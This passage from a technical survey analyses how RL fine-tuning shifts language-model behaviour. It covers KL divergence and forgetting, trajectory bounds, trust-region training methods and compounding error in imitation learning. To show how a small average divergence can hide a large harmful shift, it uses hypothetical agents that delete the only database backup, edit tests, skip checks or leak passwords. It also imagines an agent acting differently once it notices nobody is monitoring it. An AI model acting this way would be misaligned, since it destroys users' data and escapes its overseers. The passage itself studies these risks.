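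For the language-model experiments, the group trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different settings, then compared the best combinations of new and retained skill that each method achieved. They measured retained skill on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and code. The result was similar for a simulated robot that learned to pick up a can while retaining its ability to open and close drawers.

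In the image-classification experiment, the group trained a three-layer network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to identify whether a digit was odd or even. Any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer, so many policies could score perfectly. The group measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the clothing images. Over hundreds of runs, KL(R‖P) explained 93% of the variance in forgetting, KL(P‖R) explained 96%, and total variation distance explained 80%. No measure of changes to the network's weights or internal activity explained more than 58%.

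Two further tests support the view that the final distribution matters more than the training method. When the group chose training labels that minimized the KL divergence, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused less forgetting than RL. A network trained to copy an RL-trained one retained about as much as its teacher. The group then used the science questions, which were about chemistry, to test which feature of RL keeps the divergence small. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that also learned from wrong answers, but took none of its examples from the model, behaved like SFT. This suggests that RL's advantage comes from training on the model's own samples.

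The group also explained why RL seems to alter only a small share of a model's parameters. Training often stores weights in bfloat16, a low-precision number format, and many of RL's small updates are lost to rounding. With a more precise format, performance was the same, but the updates were no longer sparse. Rounding does not explain the sparse changes in next-token probabilities.

### RL compared with supervised fine-tuning

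The Qwen Pilot Team found that fine-tuning does not always produce sparse changes. It trained Qwen2.5-32B by SFT on 42,000 examples from a dataset of DeepSeek-R1's answers. This produced higher divergence across the whole response than DAPO did, and more often promoted tokens to which the base model gave low probability. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of data and numbers of steps, the relative change in the model's weights was 0.0014 after RL and 0.0035 after SFT.

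Some of this contrast may depend on the choice of teacher. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that RL strengthens every successful strategy the model already uses, while SFT strengthens only those in the demonstrations. SFT should therefore cause more forgetting, but how much more depends on how well the teacher matches the student. After SFT on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B, the related Qwen3-14B-Base forgot much less than Gemma-3-12B-IT, which is from another family, and even outperformed the RL models on GPQA-Diamond.

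Training settings may matter just as much. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran several earlier comparisons with lower learning rates and smaller batches. On a tool-use task, a gentler SFT run scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new skill than the run that scored highest on it, but 9.27 points higher on earlier skills. When Llama-3.1-8B learned general-knowledge questions, a well-chosen SFT run matched GRPO on the new task and lost essentially none of the earlier skills. These results seriously challenge the claim that a model must learn from its own samples to avoid forgetting.

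The new experiments do not settle the matter. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried a range of learning rates and batch sizes and still found that RL caused less forgetting, though they used a smaller model. Most of the new experiments compared SFT with self-distillation, which trains on the model's own outputs as RL does, rather than with RL itself. Self-distillation still did better on bar-exam questions, where it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. The results are also compatible with the link between KL and forgetting, since a gentler SFT run may stay closer to the starting model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) suggests a middle position. It found that SFT causes much less forgetting when the model regenerates its training answers at every epoch, but that using answers generated only once, by the initial model, was not enough.

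The link between KL and forgetting may vary between tasks. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured the average per-token KL of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on their training data. On one dataset, a higher KL went with more forgetting, as RL's Razor predicts. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, a higher KL often went with less forgetting. Each correlation used only six runs, so this evidence is weak.

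Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT and then continued with RL. The RL model retained more earlier skill than the SFT model, even though its outputs on the earlier tasks had a larger KL divergence from the original model's. It also preserved about 68% of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that the original used for science questions, against 52% after SFT. This comparison does not directly test the result of Shenfeld and colleagues, who measured KL on the new task and trained RL and SFT models separately.

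RL can still cause substantial forgetting. Luo and colleagues, whose vision-language models lost earlier skills under RL, argue that previous tests understated the problem. Some used datasets two to seven years older than the model, which it might have seen in pretraining, and one based its conclusions on a single jigsaw task. Luo and colleagues' benchmark uses five varied tasks released between May and October 2025, and models trained with SFT also forgot substantially on it.

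## How far the states a model reaches can shift

A model that attempts the same task twice will usually write two different answers, even though its divergence from itself is zero, because the software samples every token at random. At the earlier choice between "Done" and "Wait", two independent draws from the base model disagree 18% of the time, so two attempts with 20 such choices match on all of them only about 2% of the time. Comparing one rollout from the base model with one from its RL descendant therefore reveals little about the effect of RL, since random sampling alone would probably have made them differ.

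State shift is a difference in how often two models reach each state. Suppose a coding agent has edited a test file by its 50th turn in 1% of attempts before RL and in 20% afterwards. Detecting this shift requires comparing many attempts from each model. The total variation distance between the two models' state distributions measures the shift at a given step. Here it is at least 0.19, the difference between 20% and 1%.

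Some systems avoid random variation by always choosing the most likely token. Each model then gives one answer to each prompt, so the total variation distance between the two models' answers is either 0 or 1. If RL raises a token's probability from 0.49 to 0.51, making it the most likely, the distance jumps from 0 to 1 even though the probabilities have hardly changed.

The third premise of the small-update argument is that close trajectory distributions lead to similar states and results. Two standard inequalities limit how far the states can shift, one using total variation distance and the other using KL divergence.

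### Pairing the two models' rollouts

Both models can be run on shared random numbers, using an arrangement (called a coupling) that makes them choose the same token as often as possible. As long as their rollouts agree, both models are in the same state. If the total variation distance between their next-token distributions is at most 0.001 in every state, they choose the same next token with a probability of at least 0.999, so they agree for 1,000 steps with a probability of at least 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

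An event can happen in one rollout and not the other only if the pair has split. So no event within those 1,000 steps can differ in probability by more than 63 percentage points between the models. If ε is the largest per-step distance in any state, the general limit is

total variation after T steps ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a version in which every position has its own ε. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to agents. Its two rollouts also share the environment's randomness, so they can diverge only when the models produce different tokens.

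The limit weakens quickly as rollouts get longer. Over the 5,000 tokens of the programming example, the guaranteed chance of complete agreement falls to 0.7%, so the limit allows almost any difference in behaviour. It also treats two rollouts as completely different once they split, even if they split over a comma and then fix the same bug.

### Pinsker's inequality

The second limit starts from the accumulated KL:

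total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

By the chain rule, the KL between the two models' distributions over states at step t is the sum of the per-token KLs before that step. Pinsker's inequality converts this sum into a limit on the total variation distance between the distributions. If the per-token KL is at most δ, that limit is √((t − 1)δ/2), so doubling it takes about four times as many tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use the smaller of this limit and the coupling limit.

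Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to 0.1 when the trajectory KL is 0.02 nats, and to 0.5 when it is 0.5 nats. At 2 nats the limit is 1, the largest value the distance can take, so the bound is no longer informative. The inequality holds for both directions of the KL because total variation distance is symmetric, so the smaller KL gives the tighter limit.

The two limits can differ greatly even when the per-step distance is the same. In both rows below, the models' distributions differ by 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, and earlier tokens do not affect later ones.

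| Change at each step | Coupling limit | Pinsker's limit | Actual total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two tokens rises from 0.500 to 0.501 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| A token that the base model never writes rises from 0 to 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

In the first row, the descendant writes the token 501 times on average and the base model 500 times, but chance moves either count by about 16, so the trajectories look almost the same. In the second row, the base model never writes the new token, so a single appearance shows that the descendant wrote the text. The token appears at least once in 63% of rollouts. A harmful action that the base model never takes would follow the same pattern, for which the coupling limit is exact.

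### From trajectories to outcomes

Users usually care about an outcome, such as whether the tests pass or whether the agent sent an email. If the same procedure determines the outcome from either model's trajectory, the chain rule splits the trajectory KL into two parts:

trajectory KL = KL between outcomes + average KL between trajectories that share an outcome

Neither part can be negative, so the KL between outcomes cannot exceed the trajectory KL, a result known as the data processing inequality. Any evidence in the outcome about which model produced it was already in the trajectory. The same inequality holds for total variation distance. Both versions hold even if the scoring is partly random, as long as the same scorer judges both models. The state at step 500 is also derived from the trajectory, by dropping everything after that step, so the state shift at any step is at most the total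 variation distance between complete trajectories.

This inequality also means that a measured change in outcomes sets a minimum for the change in trajectories. DAPO raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8.2% to 44.8%, so the total variation distance between the two models' trajectories, averaged over the problems, is at least 0.366. In the Olmo model that Wang and colleagues trained, RL raised the probability of one opening from 0.14 to 0.65, so the state shift is at least 0.51 once that opening is complete.

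SimpleRL's accuracy gain from 8.2% to 25.5% means that the total variation distance between its responses and the base model's is at least 0.17. In the swapping experiments, bringing the base model to SimpleRL's accuracy took 38 changed tokens per response, each at a position with a JS divergence above 0.03. That implies a total variation distance of at least 0.043 at each position, so the coupling limit, which adds up these distances, is at least 1.6. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the general limits give no useful maximum, and the true distance could be anywhere from 0.17 to 1.

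### A spelling change and an irreversible choice

The size of the trajectory KL is a poor predictor of outcomes, as two invented cases show. In the first, a coding agent writes either "initialise" or "initialize" at 200 places in its comments. The base model chooses each spelling with probability 0.5, whatever it wrote before, and RL raises the probability of "initialize" to 0.99. The code runs the same either way, and the spelling doesn't affect the agent's other choices.

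In the second case, the agent reaches one point where it can delete the only backup of a database. The base model does so with a probability of 0.001 and the RL descendant with a probability of 0.5. Everything else stays the same. The KL(R‖P) of this choice is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.999) ≈ 2.76 nats

| | Spelling | Irreversible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory KL | 127 nats | 2.76 nats |
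| Average over 10,000 tokens | 0.0127 nats | 0.00028 nats |
| Total variation between trajectories | almost 1 | 0.499 |
| Total variation between outcomes | 0 | 0.499 |

The spelling change has 46 times the trajectory KL but no effect on the result. Even its state shift is almost complete, because a reader can nearly always tell from the text so far which model wrote it. The deletion adds so little KL that an average over 10,000 tokens would look like zero on most plots, yet the descendant destroys the backup in half of all rollouts. Ranking the two updates by average KL would put the harmless spelling change far above the deletion.

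The second change would require little KL divergence even from a much rarer starting point. If the base model deleted the backup once in a million attempts, raising that rate to one in two would require 6.2 nats, or 0.0006 nats per token, because KL grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. Real updates lie between the two cases, since dozens or hundreds of changed tokens contributed to the gains on mathematics problems.

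### Reward-error bounds in Trust Region Masking

Li and colleagues apply these limits to a mismatch that arises during training. Developers generate responses with one copy of a model (the rollout policy) and compute updates with another (the training policy), and the two give slightly different probabilities. They differ because the generating software rounds numbers differently and because the responses may come from an older version of the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, a tiny numerical difference can also change which subnetworks are used and sharply change a token's probability.

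The training objective scores the training policy's token choices on prefixes the rollout policy generated, as if both policies reached the same states. For rewards between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues bound the resulting error, the gap between the true change in expected reward and the change the objective predicts.

Their bounds add up one term for each position. Each term multiplies the largest effect that the changed choice at that position can have on expected reward by the largest shift in the states before it. If the per-step total variation distance is at most ε, the first factor is at most 2ε and coupling limits the second to (t − 1)ε. Another factor of 2 comes from converting a distance between distributions into a difference between averages. The classical bound is therefore

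4ε² × (0 + 1 + … + (T − 1)) = 2T(T − 1)ε²

The sum grows as T² because it has T terms and each is larger than the one before. The same pattern appears in theorems on imitation learning. With Pinsker's inequality, the state shift grows only as the square root of the position, so the sum grows as T^(3/2). A third version uses the same limit at every position, a limit on the whole trajectory's shift, so its terms don't grow with position and their sum grows as T.

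The main example has T = 4,096 tokens and a maximum per-token KL of 0.0001 nats. The last column also uses a maximum per-token total variation distance of 0.005.

| Limit on state shift | Growth with length | Error bound from KL alone | Error bound from KL and total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling (classical) | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| Pinsker, on the KL so far | T^(3/2) | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| One limit for the whole trajectory | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |

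Li and colleagues call the classical bound vacuous because it exceeds the maximum reward of 1, but the 4.1 in their own guarantee, which they present as non-vacuous, also exceeds 1. The guarantee applies only if the objective predicts a gain of more than 4.1, and no true gain can exceed 1. In the KL-only column, the T^(3/2) bound falls below 1 only for responses shorter than about 380 tokens.

The last row of the table also needs extra assumptions. A maximum of 0.0001 nats per token allows a trajectory KL of up to 0.41 nats over 4,096 tokens, but the example assumes 0.01. The figure of 4.1 also requires a trajectory total variation distance of 0.05. With a trajectory KL of 0.41, the bound of 8.2 would become 52, which is worse than the row above. The bound grows in proportion to T only if the trajectory KL stays fixed as responses get longer.

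The two policies can behave similarly even when the error bound is large. Under the same assumptions, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between their trajectories to 0.07, so their expected rewards differ by at most 0.07. The error bound is larger because the objective sums predictions for every token, so their possible errors add up.

The chain rule, the coupling limit, Pinsker's inequality and the data processing inequality hold for any two policies in the same environment, including a base model and its RL descendant. The example's numbers do not apply to that pair, because the example compares two nearly identical copies of one model. At each of SimpleRL's 38 changed tokens, the KL must have been at least 0.0037 nats, or 37 times the example's maximum.

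Trust Region Masking, Li and colleagues' method, leaves a whole response out of the update if the KL at any token exceeds a threshold. The guarantee requires every reachable state to meet the threshold, but the software can check only the states it has sampled. Training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics stayed stable under this rule with a threshold of 0.05 nats. That threshold is 500 times the maximum in the worked example, so the stability is evidence for the method but not for the numerical guarantee. The rule also rejects long responses more often. If one token in 10,000 breaks the threshold independently of the others, 66% of responses with 4,096 tokens pass, but only 2% of those with 40,960 do.

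### Maximum or average divergence

Li and colleagues argue that limiting the average divergence is not enough. Their proof uses a state that the rollout policy enters with probability p. The KL between the two policies is 1 nat in that state, and the policies agree everywhere else, so the trajectory KL is p. If the policy enters the state once in 10,000 attempts, the total is only 0.0001 nats, even though the policies differ by 1 nat there. This is a serious problem for the small-update argument, because a situation that is rare in training, such as an agent finding that nobody is monitoring it, could be common in deployment.

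They conclude that every reward-error bound must depend on the maximum per-token divergence. However, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove one that does not. For rewards between 0 and 1, they give two bounds on the same error:

- 2T(T − 1) × (the largest per-token total variation distance)²
- 4 × (the sum of the per-token distances over a response, averaged over responses)

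For the deleted backup, with the base model as the rollout policy, the first bound is about 50 million and the second is about 2. Both exceed 1, but the second reflects that the models differ at only one of 10,000 tokens. Qi and colleagues also prove that the averaged sum is an upper limit on the total variation distance between trajectories. For the backup, this limit equals the actual distance, 0.499. But the averaged sum, like the trajectory KL, depends on the tasks used to measure it.

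Training experiments support parts of both positions. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems and found that a few large shifts in token probability could make training collapse. Training stabilized when they blocked updates on wrong answers for tokens whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5, but not when they blocked only those for tokens whose probability had fallen by at least 0.8. At most 0.5% of updates involved shifts above 0.5, so an average over all tokens could easily have hidden them.

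DPPO limits how much probability each update can move, whereas the usual limit applies to the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 would trigger the usual limit because it is a hundredfold change, although it moves only about 0.01 of the probability. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19, but its ratio is 0.81, which a common setting allows. This matters for the forum argument that limits on action probabilities keep a model's behaviour familiar, because the usual limit can allow large changes in the probabilities of a model's most likely actions.

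Mao and colleagues compared two rules for rejecting whole responses, one based on the largest token divergence and the other on the average. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, the best average score on three years of AIME problems was 20.3% under the maximum rule and 49.0% under the average rule. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, which has no separate experts, the scores were much closer, at 26.7% and 28.0%. One plausible explanation is that numerical jumps between experts produce isolated spikes in token divergence, so the maximum rule rejects many useful responses.

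Hu and colleagues also use an average over the response, and they compared rejecting whole responses with rejecting single tokens, using the same measure and threshold for both. The run that rejected single tokens reached 51.9% on AMC23, a set of competition problems, and then fell to 26.3% by update 1,237. The run that rejected whole responses was stable through 2,160 updates and ended at 53.1%. They explain that leaving a token out of an update does not remove it from the prefixes of later tokens, so the model still trains on the states that the token led to.

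They acknowledge that their measure misses shifts in probability among the tokens that were not sampled, because it compares the two policies only on the probability of the sampled token and the combined probability of all the others. It therefore gives a lower bound on the KL divergence, and a response can pass the check even if the policies differ by more than the threshold allows.

### Why early tokens weigh more

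An early difference can affect more states than a late one. The error bound of Mao and colleagues weights a difference at position t in proportion to T − t, the number of tokens still to come. In a 10,000-token response, a difference at token 100 therefore has 99 times the weight of an equal difference at token 9,900.

The training method CPPO limits how far each token can diverge. The limit is strictest at the start of a response and 25% looser by the end. A running budget also tightens the limit for later tokens when earlier ones have diverged a lot. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, CPPO scored 54.8% on the AIME problems, against 49.2% for DPPO with the same divergence measure and base threshold. The gains on three smaller models were between 1.9 and 3.7 points. The 30B run had both the largest gain and the longest responses, as the theory would suggest, but it also used the largest model, so the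 comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

To isolate the effect of order, Mao and colleagues also assigned the same limits to random positions, and Qwen3-1.7B did worse than with the strict limits first. This supports the view that position matters for stable training on mathematics, where an early choice of approach shapes the rest of the solution.

Late differences can still do harm. The weight T − t applies to the error in the training objective, which builds up over all the states that follow a difference. The limit on how much the final outcome can change is the sum of the per-token distances, with every position weighted equally. An agent that deletes the backup in its last turn does the same damage as one that deletes it in its first.

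## Compounding error in imitation learning

The coupling limit treats two rollouts as completely different from the step where they split. How much the split matters depends on what happens afterwards, which is a central question in the theory of imitation learning. In imitation learning, a program called the learner copies an expert, which may be a person or another program. The learner sees demonstrations but no reward.

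### Behaviour cloning and the quadratic bound

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. Developers record the states that the expert visits and the actions it takes, then train the learner to predict the action from the state. A driving program might learn to predict steering angles from camera images recorded while a person drives. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings include few examples of steering back from the verge. If the program drifts there, it has little training for the situation and may drift further.

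Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how large the resulting loss can be. Suppose the learner's action differs from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the states the expert visits, and each step of the task has a cost between 0 and 1. Then, over T steps,

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

The factor of T² arises because the learner makes an average of Tε errors on the expert's states, and each error can spoil up to T steps. The rate ε measures the learner's errors only in states the expert visits. After its first error, the learner may reach states the expert doesn't visit, where it could err at every step.

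With an error probability of ε = 0.001 per step and T = 1,000 steps, the first error falls on step t with probability 0.001 × 0.999^(t−1). A learner that never recovers loses that step and all later ones, 1,001 − t in total. Summing over t gives an average loss of about 368 steps. About 37% of attempts contain no error, and the other 63% lose about 582 steps on average. A learner that loses only one step per error would lose 1 step on average, and one that loses ten per error would lose about 10.

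| Length of task | Steps lost if each error costs one | Steps lost if each error costs ten | Steps lost if the learner never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | about 1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 10 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 100 | 9,001 |

The error rate is the same throughout the table, so the differences within each row come entirely from recovery. Without recovery, the loss is 75 times as large at 1,000 steps as at 100. Growth then slows because the learner cannot lose more steps than the task contains. At 1,000 steps, the bound T²ε already equals the largest possible loss, 1,000, so it places no further limit on the loss.

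Errors can also cancel. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the same error rate and length give 284 expected mistakes. The example's formula matches a process in which each error switches the output between right and wrong, so a second error undoes the first.

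Ross and Bagnell also constructed a task on which the extra cost grows as T²ε, so knowing ε alone is not enough to prove a better bound. The example shows that a policy with this error rate can do that badly, but not that behaviour cloning would learn such a policy. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that cloning matches the expert's performance on this task after a single demonstration.

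### How DAgger changes the training states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which trains the learner on states that it reaches itself.

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations.
2. The learner attempts the task, and the expert labels each state on the way with the action it would have taken there.
3. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the process returns to the second step.

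*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes an expert who checks each of the learner's actions and supplies a better one when it disagrees. In the driving example, the person would now give the right steering angle for images taken at the verge. The expert can also control some of the steps in early rounds, when a poor learner would otherwise spend much of its time in states that a better one would never reach.

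The bound changes because the error rate now refers to the learner's own states. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + uTε

The proof uses mixed rollouts, in which the learner acts first and the expert finishes. Giving the learner one more step changes the cost only if its action at that step differs from the expert's, and the change is then at most u. After T such changes, the learner controls the whole rollout, and the total added cost is at most uTε.

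The bound is linear in T if u stays the same as tasks get longer. According to Ross and colleagues, this happens if, after a mistake, the expert can return within a few steps to states like those it would have reached otherwise. The bound depends on the expert's ability to recover because any further errors by the learner already count towards ε. If the expert cannot repair a mistake, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

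DAgger's guarantee also requires that the number of training rounds grow roughly in proportion to uT, and that some policy the learner can represent have a low error rate on all the states collected. A model too weak to learn both normal driving and recovery would not meet the second condition. In experiments on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

### When the quadratic term is unavoidable

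Rajaraman and colleagues showed that no learning method can avoid the quadratic term on every task. They studied tasks with S possible states, H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, where the learner has N demonstrations. The expert may follow a different rule at each step, so the learner can't infer the expert's action in a state at step 6 from its action in the same state at step 5. For every method, they constructed a task on which the expected loss is at least of order SH²/N, up to the maximum of H.

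In that task, nearly every action other than the expert's leads to a dead end, with no reward for the rest of the episode. The demonstrations do not cover every state, so at each step the learner has a chance of order S/N of choosing wrongly. Letting the learner question the expert during training does not help, because once it leaves the expert's path it is stuck in the dead end, where the expert's answers give no information about other states. The learner gets the most information by following the expert throughout, which yields the same data as ordinary demonstrations.

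Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, so DAgger cannot improve on it in the worst case. This agrees with DAgger's bound, because u is about H when an early mistake loses the reward for the rest of the episode.

A learner can do better than behaviour cloning if it knows how the environment responds to every action. For this case, Rajaraman and colleagues designed a method that copies a deterministic expert wherever the demonstrations show what to do. Elsewhere, it chooses actions that lead it to visit each state about as often as the expert does. Its loss is at most of order SH^(3/2)/N. At these rates, if the task doubles in length, behaviour cloning needs four times as many demonstrations to keep its loss constant, while this method needs 2.8 times as many.

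### Log loss and whole trajectories

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives conditions under which the guarantee for behaviour cloning does not depend explicitly on the length of the task. The learner minimizes the log loss, the sum over all steps of −ln of the probability it gives to the expert's action. Language-model pretraining uses the same loss. Because the probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps, minimizing this sum selects the policy that makes the complete demonstrated trajectories most likely.

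The guarantee therefore concerns a distance between whole trajectories. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions P and Q is

H²(P, Q) = Σ over trajectories of (√P − √Q)²

It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no trajectory in common. Suppose that the learner chooses among M candidate policies using n demonstrations, and that the total reward for a trajectory lies between 0 and R. Foster and colleagues prove that the squared Hellinger distance is at most 2 ln(M/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. If the expert is deterministic, the loss in expected reward is at most 4R times the squared distance, which leads to

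loss ≤ 8R ln(2M/δ) / n

With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations, a maximum reward of 1 and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.014, whether the task has 100 steps or 100,000.

The proof uses the probability that the learner departs from the expert at least once in a trajectory. For a deterministic expert, this probability is the same along the expert's rollouts as along the learner's, because the two match until the first departure. The proof can therefore switch from the expert's states to the learner's without adding a factor of T.

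The bound can still depend on the task length T through R and M. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the bound grows linearly. This assumes that M stays fixed as T grows, which is plausible if the same parameters choose the action at every step, as in a transformer. If each step has its own rule, as in the tasks of Rajaraman and colleagues, ln M grows in proportion to T, and with a reward at every step the bound becomes quadratic again.

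The guarantee is weaker when the expert samples its actions, as a language model usually samples its tokens. The loss then falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations. With a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as T². It grows only linearly in T if no single action, better or worse than the expert's usual choice, changes the expert's expected total reward by more than a fixed amount.

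In experiments with tasks of 50 to 500 steps, Foster and colleagues scaled the rewards so that the total would not depend on length. The imitator's loss was largely independent of length for a simulated walking robot, and fell slightly as episodes got longer for an Atari game. But on a language task in which small transformers had to close brackets in the right order, the loss rose with length. They attribute the increase to the expert's policy becoming more complex, and a measure of complexity based on the network's weights also rose.

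The guarantee also assumes that one of the candidates is the expert's policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where none is. Even if the best candidate is at a small squared Hellinger distance d from the expert, minimizing the log loss can select one whose distance is of order dT, up to a constant limit. The paper proves that no method that adds up separate losses for each step can avoid a factor of order T in the worst case, although its example uses separate rules for each step and an extremely small mismatch. A method that compares whole trajectories avoids the factor but is impractical to compute.

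### Continuous actions

Errors can grow much faster than T² when actions are continuous, such as the forces a robot's motors apply. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the learner's error when it acts on its own can exceed its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. For example, if each step magnifies a deviation by 5%, a deviation of 0.001 would grow to 0.13 after 100 steps and 17 after 200.

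This happens even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the effects of a disturbance die away quickly, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. In the construction that shows this, the learner cannot interact with the system and does not know how it responds. Its demonstrations fit two different systems, each with its own expert, and the corrections that stabilize one would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but would not imitate the expert. Whichever smooth policy the learner chooses, its corrections amplify small errors in at least one of the systems.

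The theorem covers smooth, deterministic learners and those that add the same random noise in every state. More complex policies can avoid exponential growth in error. Examples include action chunking, in which the learner commits to several actions at once, and diffusion policies, which generate actions by a more flexible random process. Plain behaviour cloning can also work if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states. But if the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth.

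In a simulation of the stable but difficult case, standard behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy had smaller errors, and using chunks of four or eight actions reduced them further. Random or zero inputs gave larger errors at first, but these did not build up, and both eventually had smaller errors than all the learned policies.

### Why the results are compatible

The theorems give different growth rates because they hold different things fixed as the task gets longer.

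| Result | What stays fixed | Growth of the loss with length |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Error rate on the expert's states | Up to T² |
| Ross and colleagues | Error rate on the learner's states, and the cost u of one error | Up to T |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Number of states and demonstrations, with a separate rule for each step | T² in the worst case |
| Foster and colleagues | Number of demonstrations and candidates, and the maximum total reward | No explicit growth |
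| Simchowitz and colleagues | Size of the error in continuous actions on the expert's states | Exponential in the worst case |

The horizon-free guarantee is consistent with the example with 368 lost steps. In that example, 63% of attempts depart from the expert, so the distance between the trajectories is already large. The guarantee keeps that distance small, which for a deterministic expert requires the error rate per step to fall roughly in proportion to 1/T. The learner can achieve this because longer demonstrations provide more examples for learning the same parameters.

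The exponential result is compatible with the quadratic bound because the two measure error differently. If the expert applies a force of 0.5 and the learner applies 0.5001, that counts as a full error in the quadratic bound. A learner with continuous actions almost never matches the expert's number exactly, so ε is close to 1 and the bound T²ε exceeds the total cost of the task. Simchowitz and colleagues instead measure the distance between the actions, which can start tiny and grow. A language model chooses from a finite set of tokens, so their theorem does not apply directly to text.

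### The base model as expert

The basic bounds don't require the expert to be good at the task, so we can treat the base model as the expert and its RL descendant as the learner. The cost can be any feature of behaviour scored from 0 to 1 at each step, such as whether a coding agent skipped a check, even if RL never used that score as a reward.

Rajaraman and colleagues extend the quadratic bound to policies that choose at random, using total variation distance in place of the error rate. If the average distance between the two models' choices is ε on the base model's states, the expected total of any such score can differ by at most T²ε. At ε = 0.001, this limits the difference to 10 skipped checks over 100 steps but sets no useful limit over 1,000 steps. Some outcomes, such as whether the agent leaked a password, get only one score, at the end of the task. Rohatgi and colleagues note that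 the largest possible difference for these outcomes is the total variation distance between trajectories. The coupling bounds therefore apply.

The proof of DAgger's linear bound also contains an exact equation that holds for any two policies in the same environment:

descendant's expected outcome − base model's expected outcome = Σₜ average effect of the descendant's choice at step t

The effect of a descendant's choice is how much it changes the expected outcome, compared with the base model's own choice, if the base model then finishes the task. Effects can be positive or negative, and the average covers the states that the descendant reaches. DAPO raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 36.6 percentage points with responses of roughly 3,600 tokens, so the average effect was about 0.01 points per token. The Qwen Pilot Team tested something similar with capped swaps, after which the base model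 finished the answer.

This equation leads to a sound version of the small-update argument. Suppose that swapping one token for another, then letting the base model finish the task, never changes the chance of a leaked password by more than one percentage point. Suppose also that the total variation distance per token averages 0.001 on the descendant's states. Over 5,000 tokens, RL can then change the chance of a leak by at most 5,000 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 5 percentage points. The argument needs both a small divergence and evidence that no single token has a large effect. It gives no useful limit for an agent that can delete the only backup, because one choice can change the probability of that outcome by nearly 100 percentage points.

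Only part of Foster and colleagues' horizon-free guarantee carries over to a base model and its RL descendant. The part that converts trajectory distance into a limit on lost reward has a version for any two policies. But the part that keeps this distance small relies on the learner being trained to copy the expert's demonstrations. RL trains the descendant to earn reward, which does not ensure that the distance stays small.

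### Where the comparison fails

Imitation learning treats every departure from the expert as a potential error. A departure from the base model may be a correction, a harmless change of wording or a new fault, and ε includes all three. Improvements can also compound. Suppose a task fails at the first wrong step, and RL reduces the rate of wrong steps from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The total variation distance is only 0.0009 per step, but over 1,000 steps the success rate rises from 37% to 90%. A large change in results from small per-step differences is therefore not evidence that the descendant has become worse.

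The usual explanation for compounding error also fits RL poorly. A cloned driver can't recover at the edge of the road because it trained on the expert's drives, which rarely go there. The descendant trains on its own responses, so it learns from the states that follow its own mistakes. This resembles DAgger, except that DAgger also trains the learner to take the expert's action in each new state, while a reward does not train the descendant to do what the base model would have done. The reward can teach the descendant to recover well enough to complete the task while moving it further from the base model's behaviour. A KL penalty towards the base model comes closer to DAgger if training applies it in the states that the descendant reaches.

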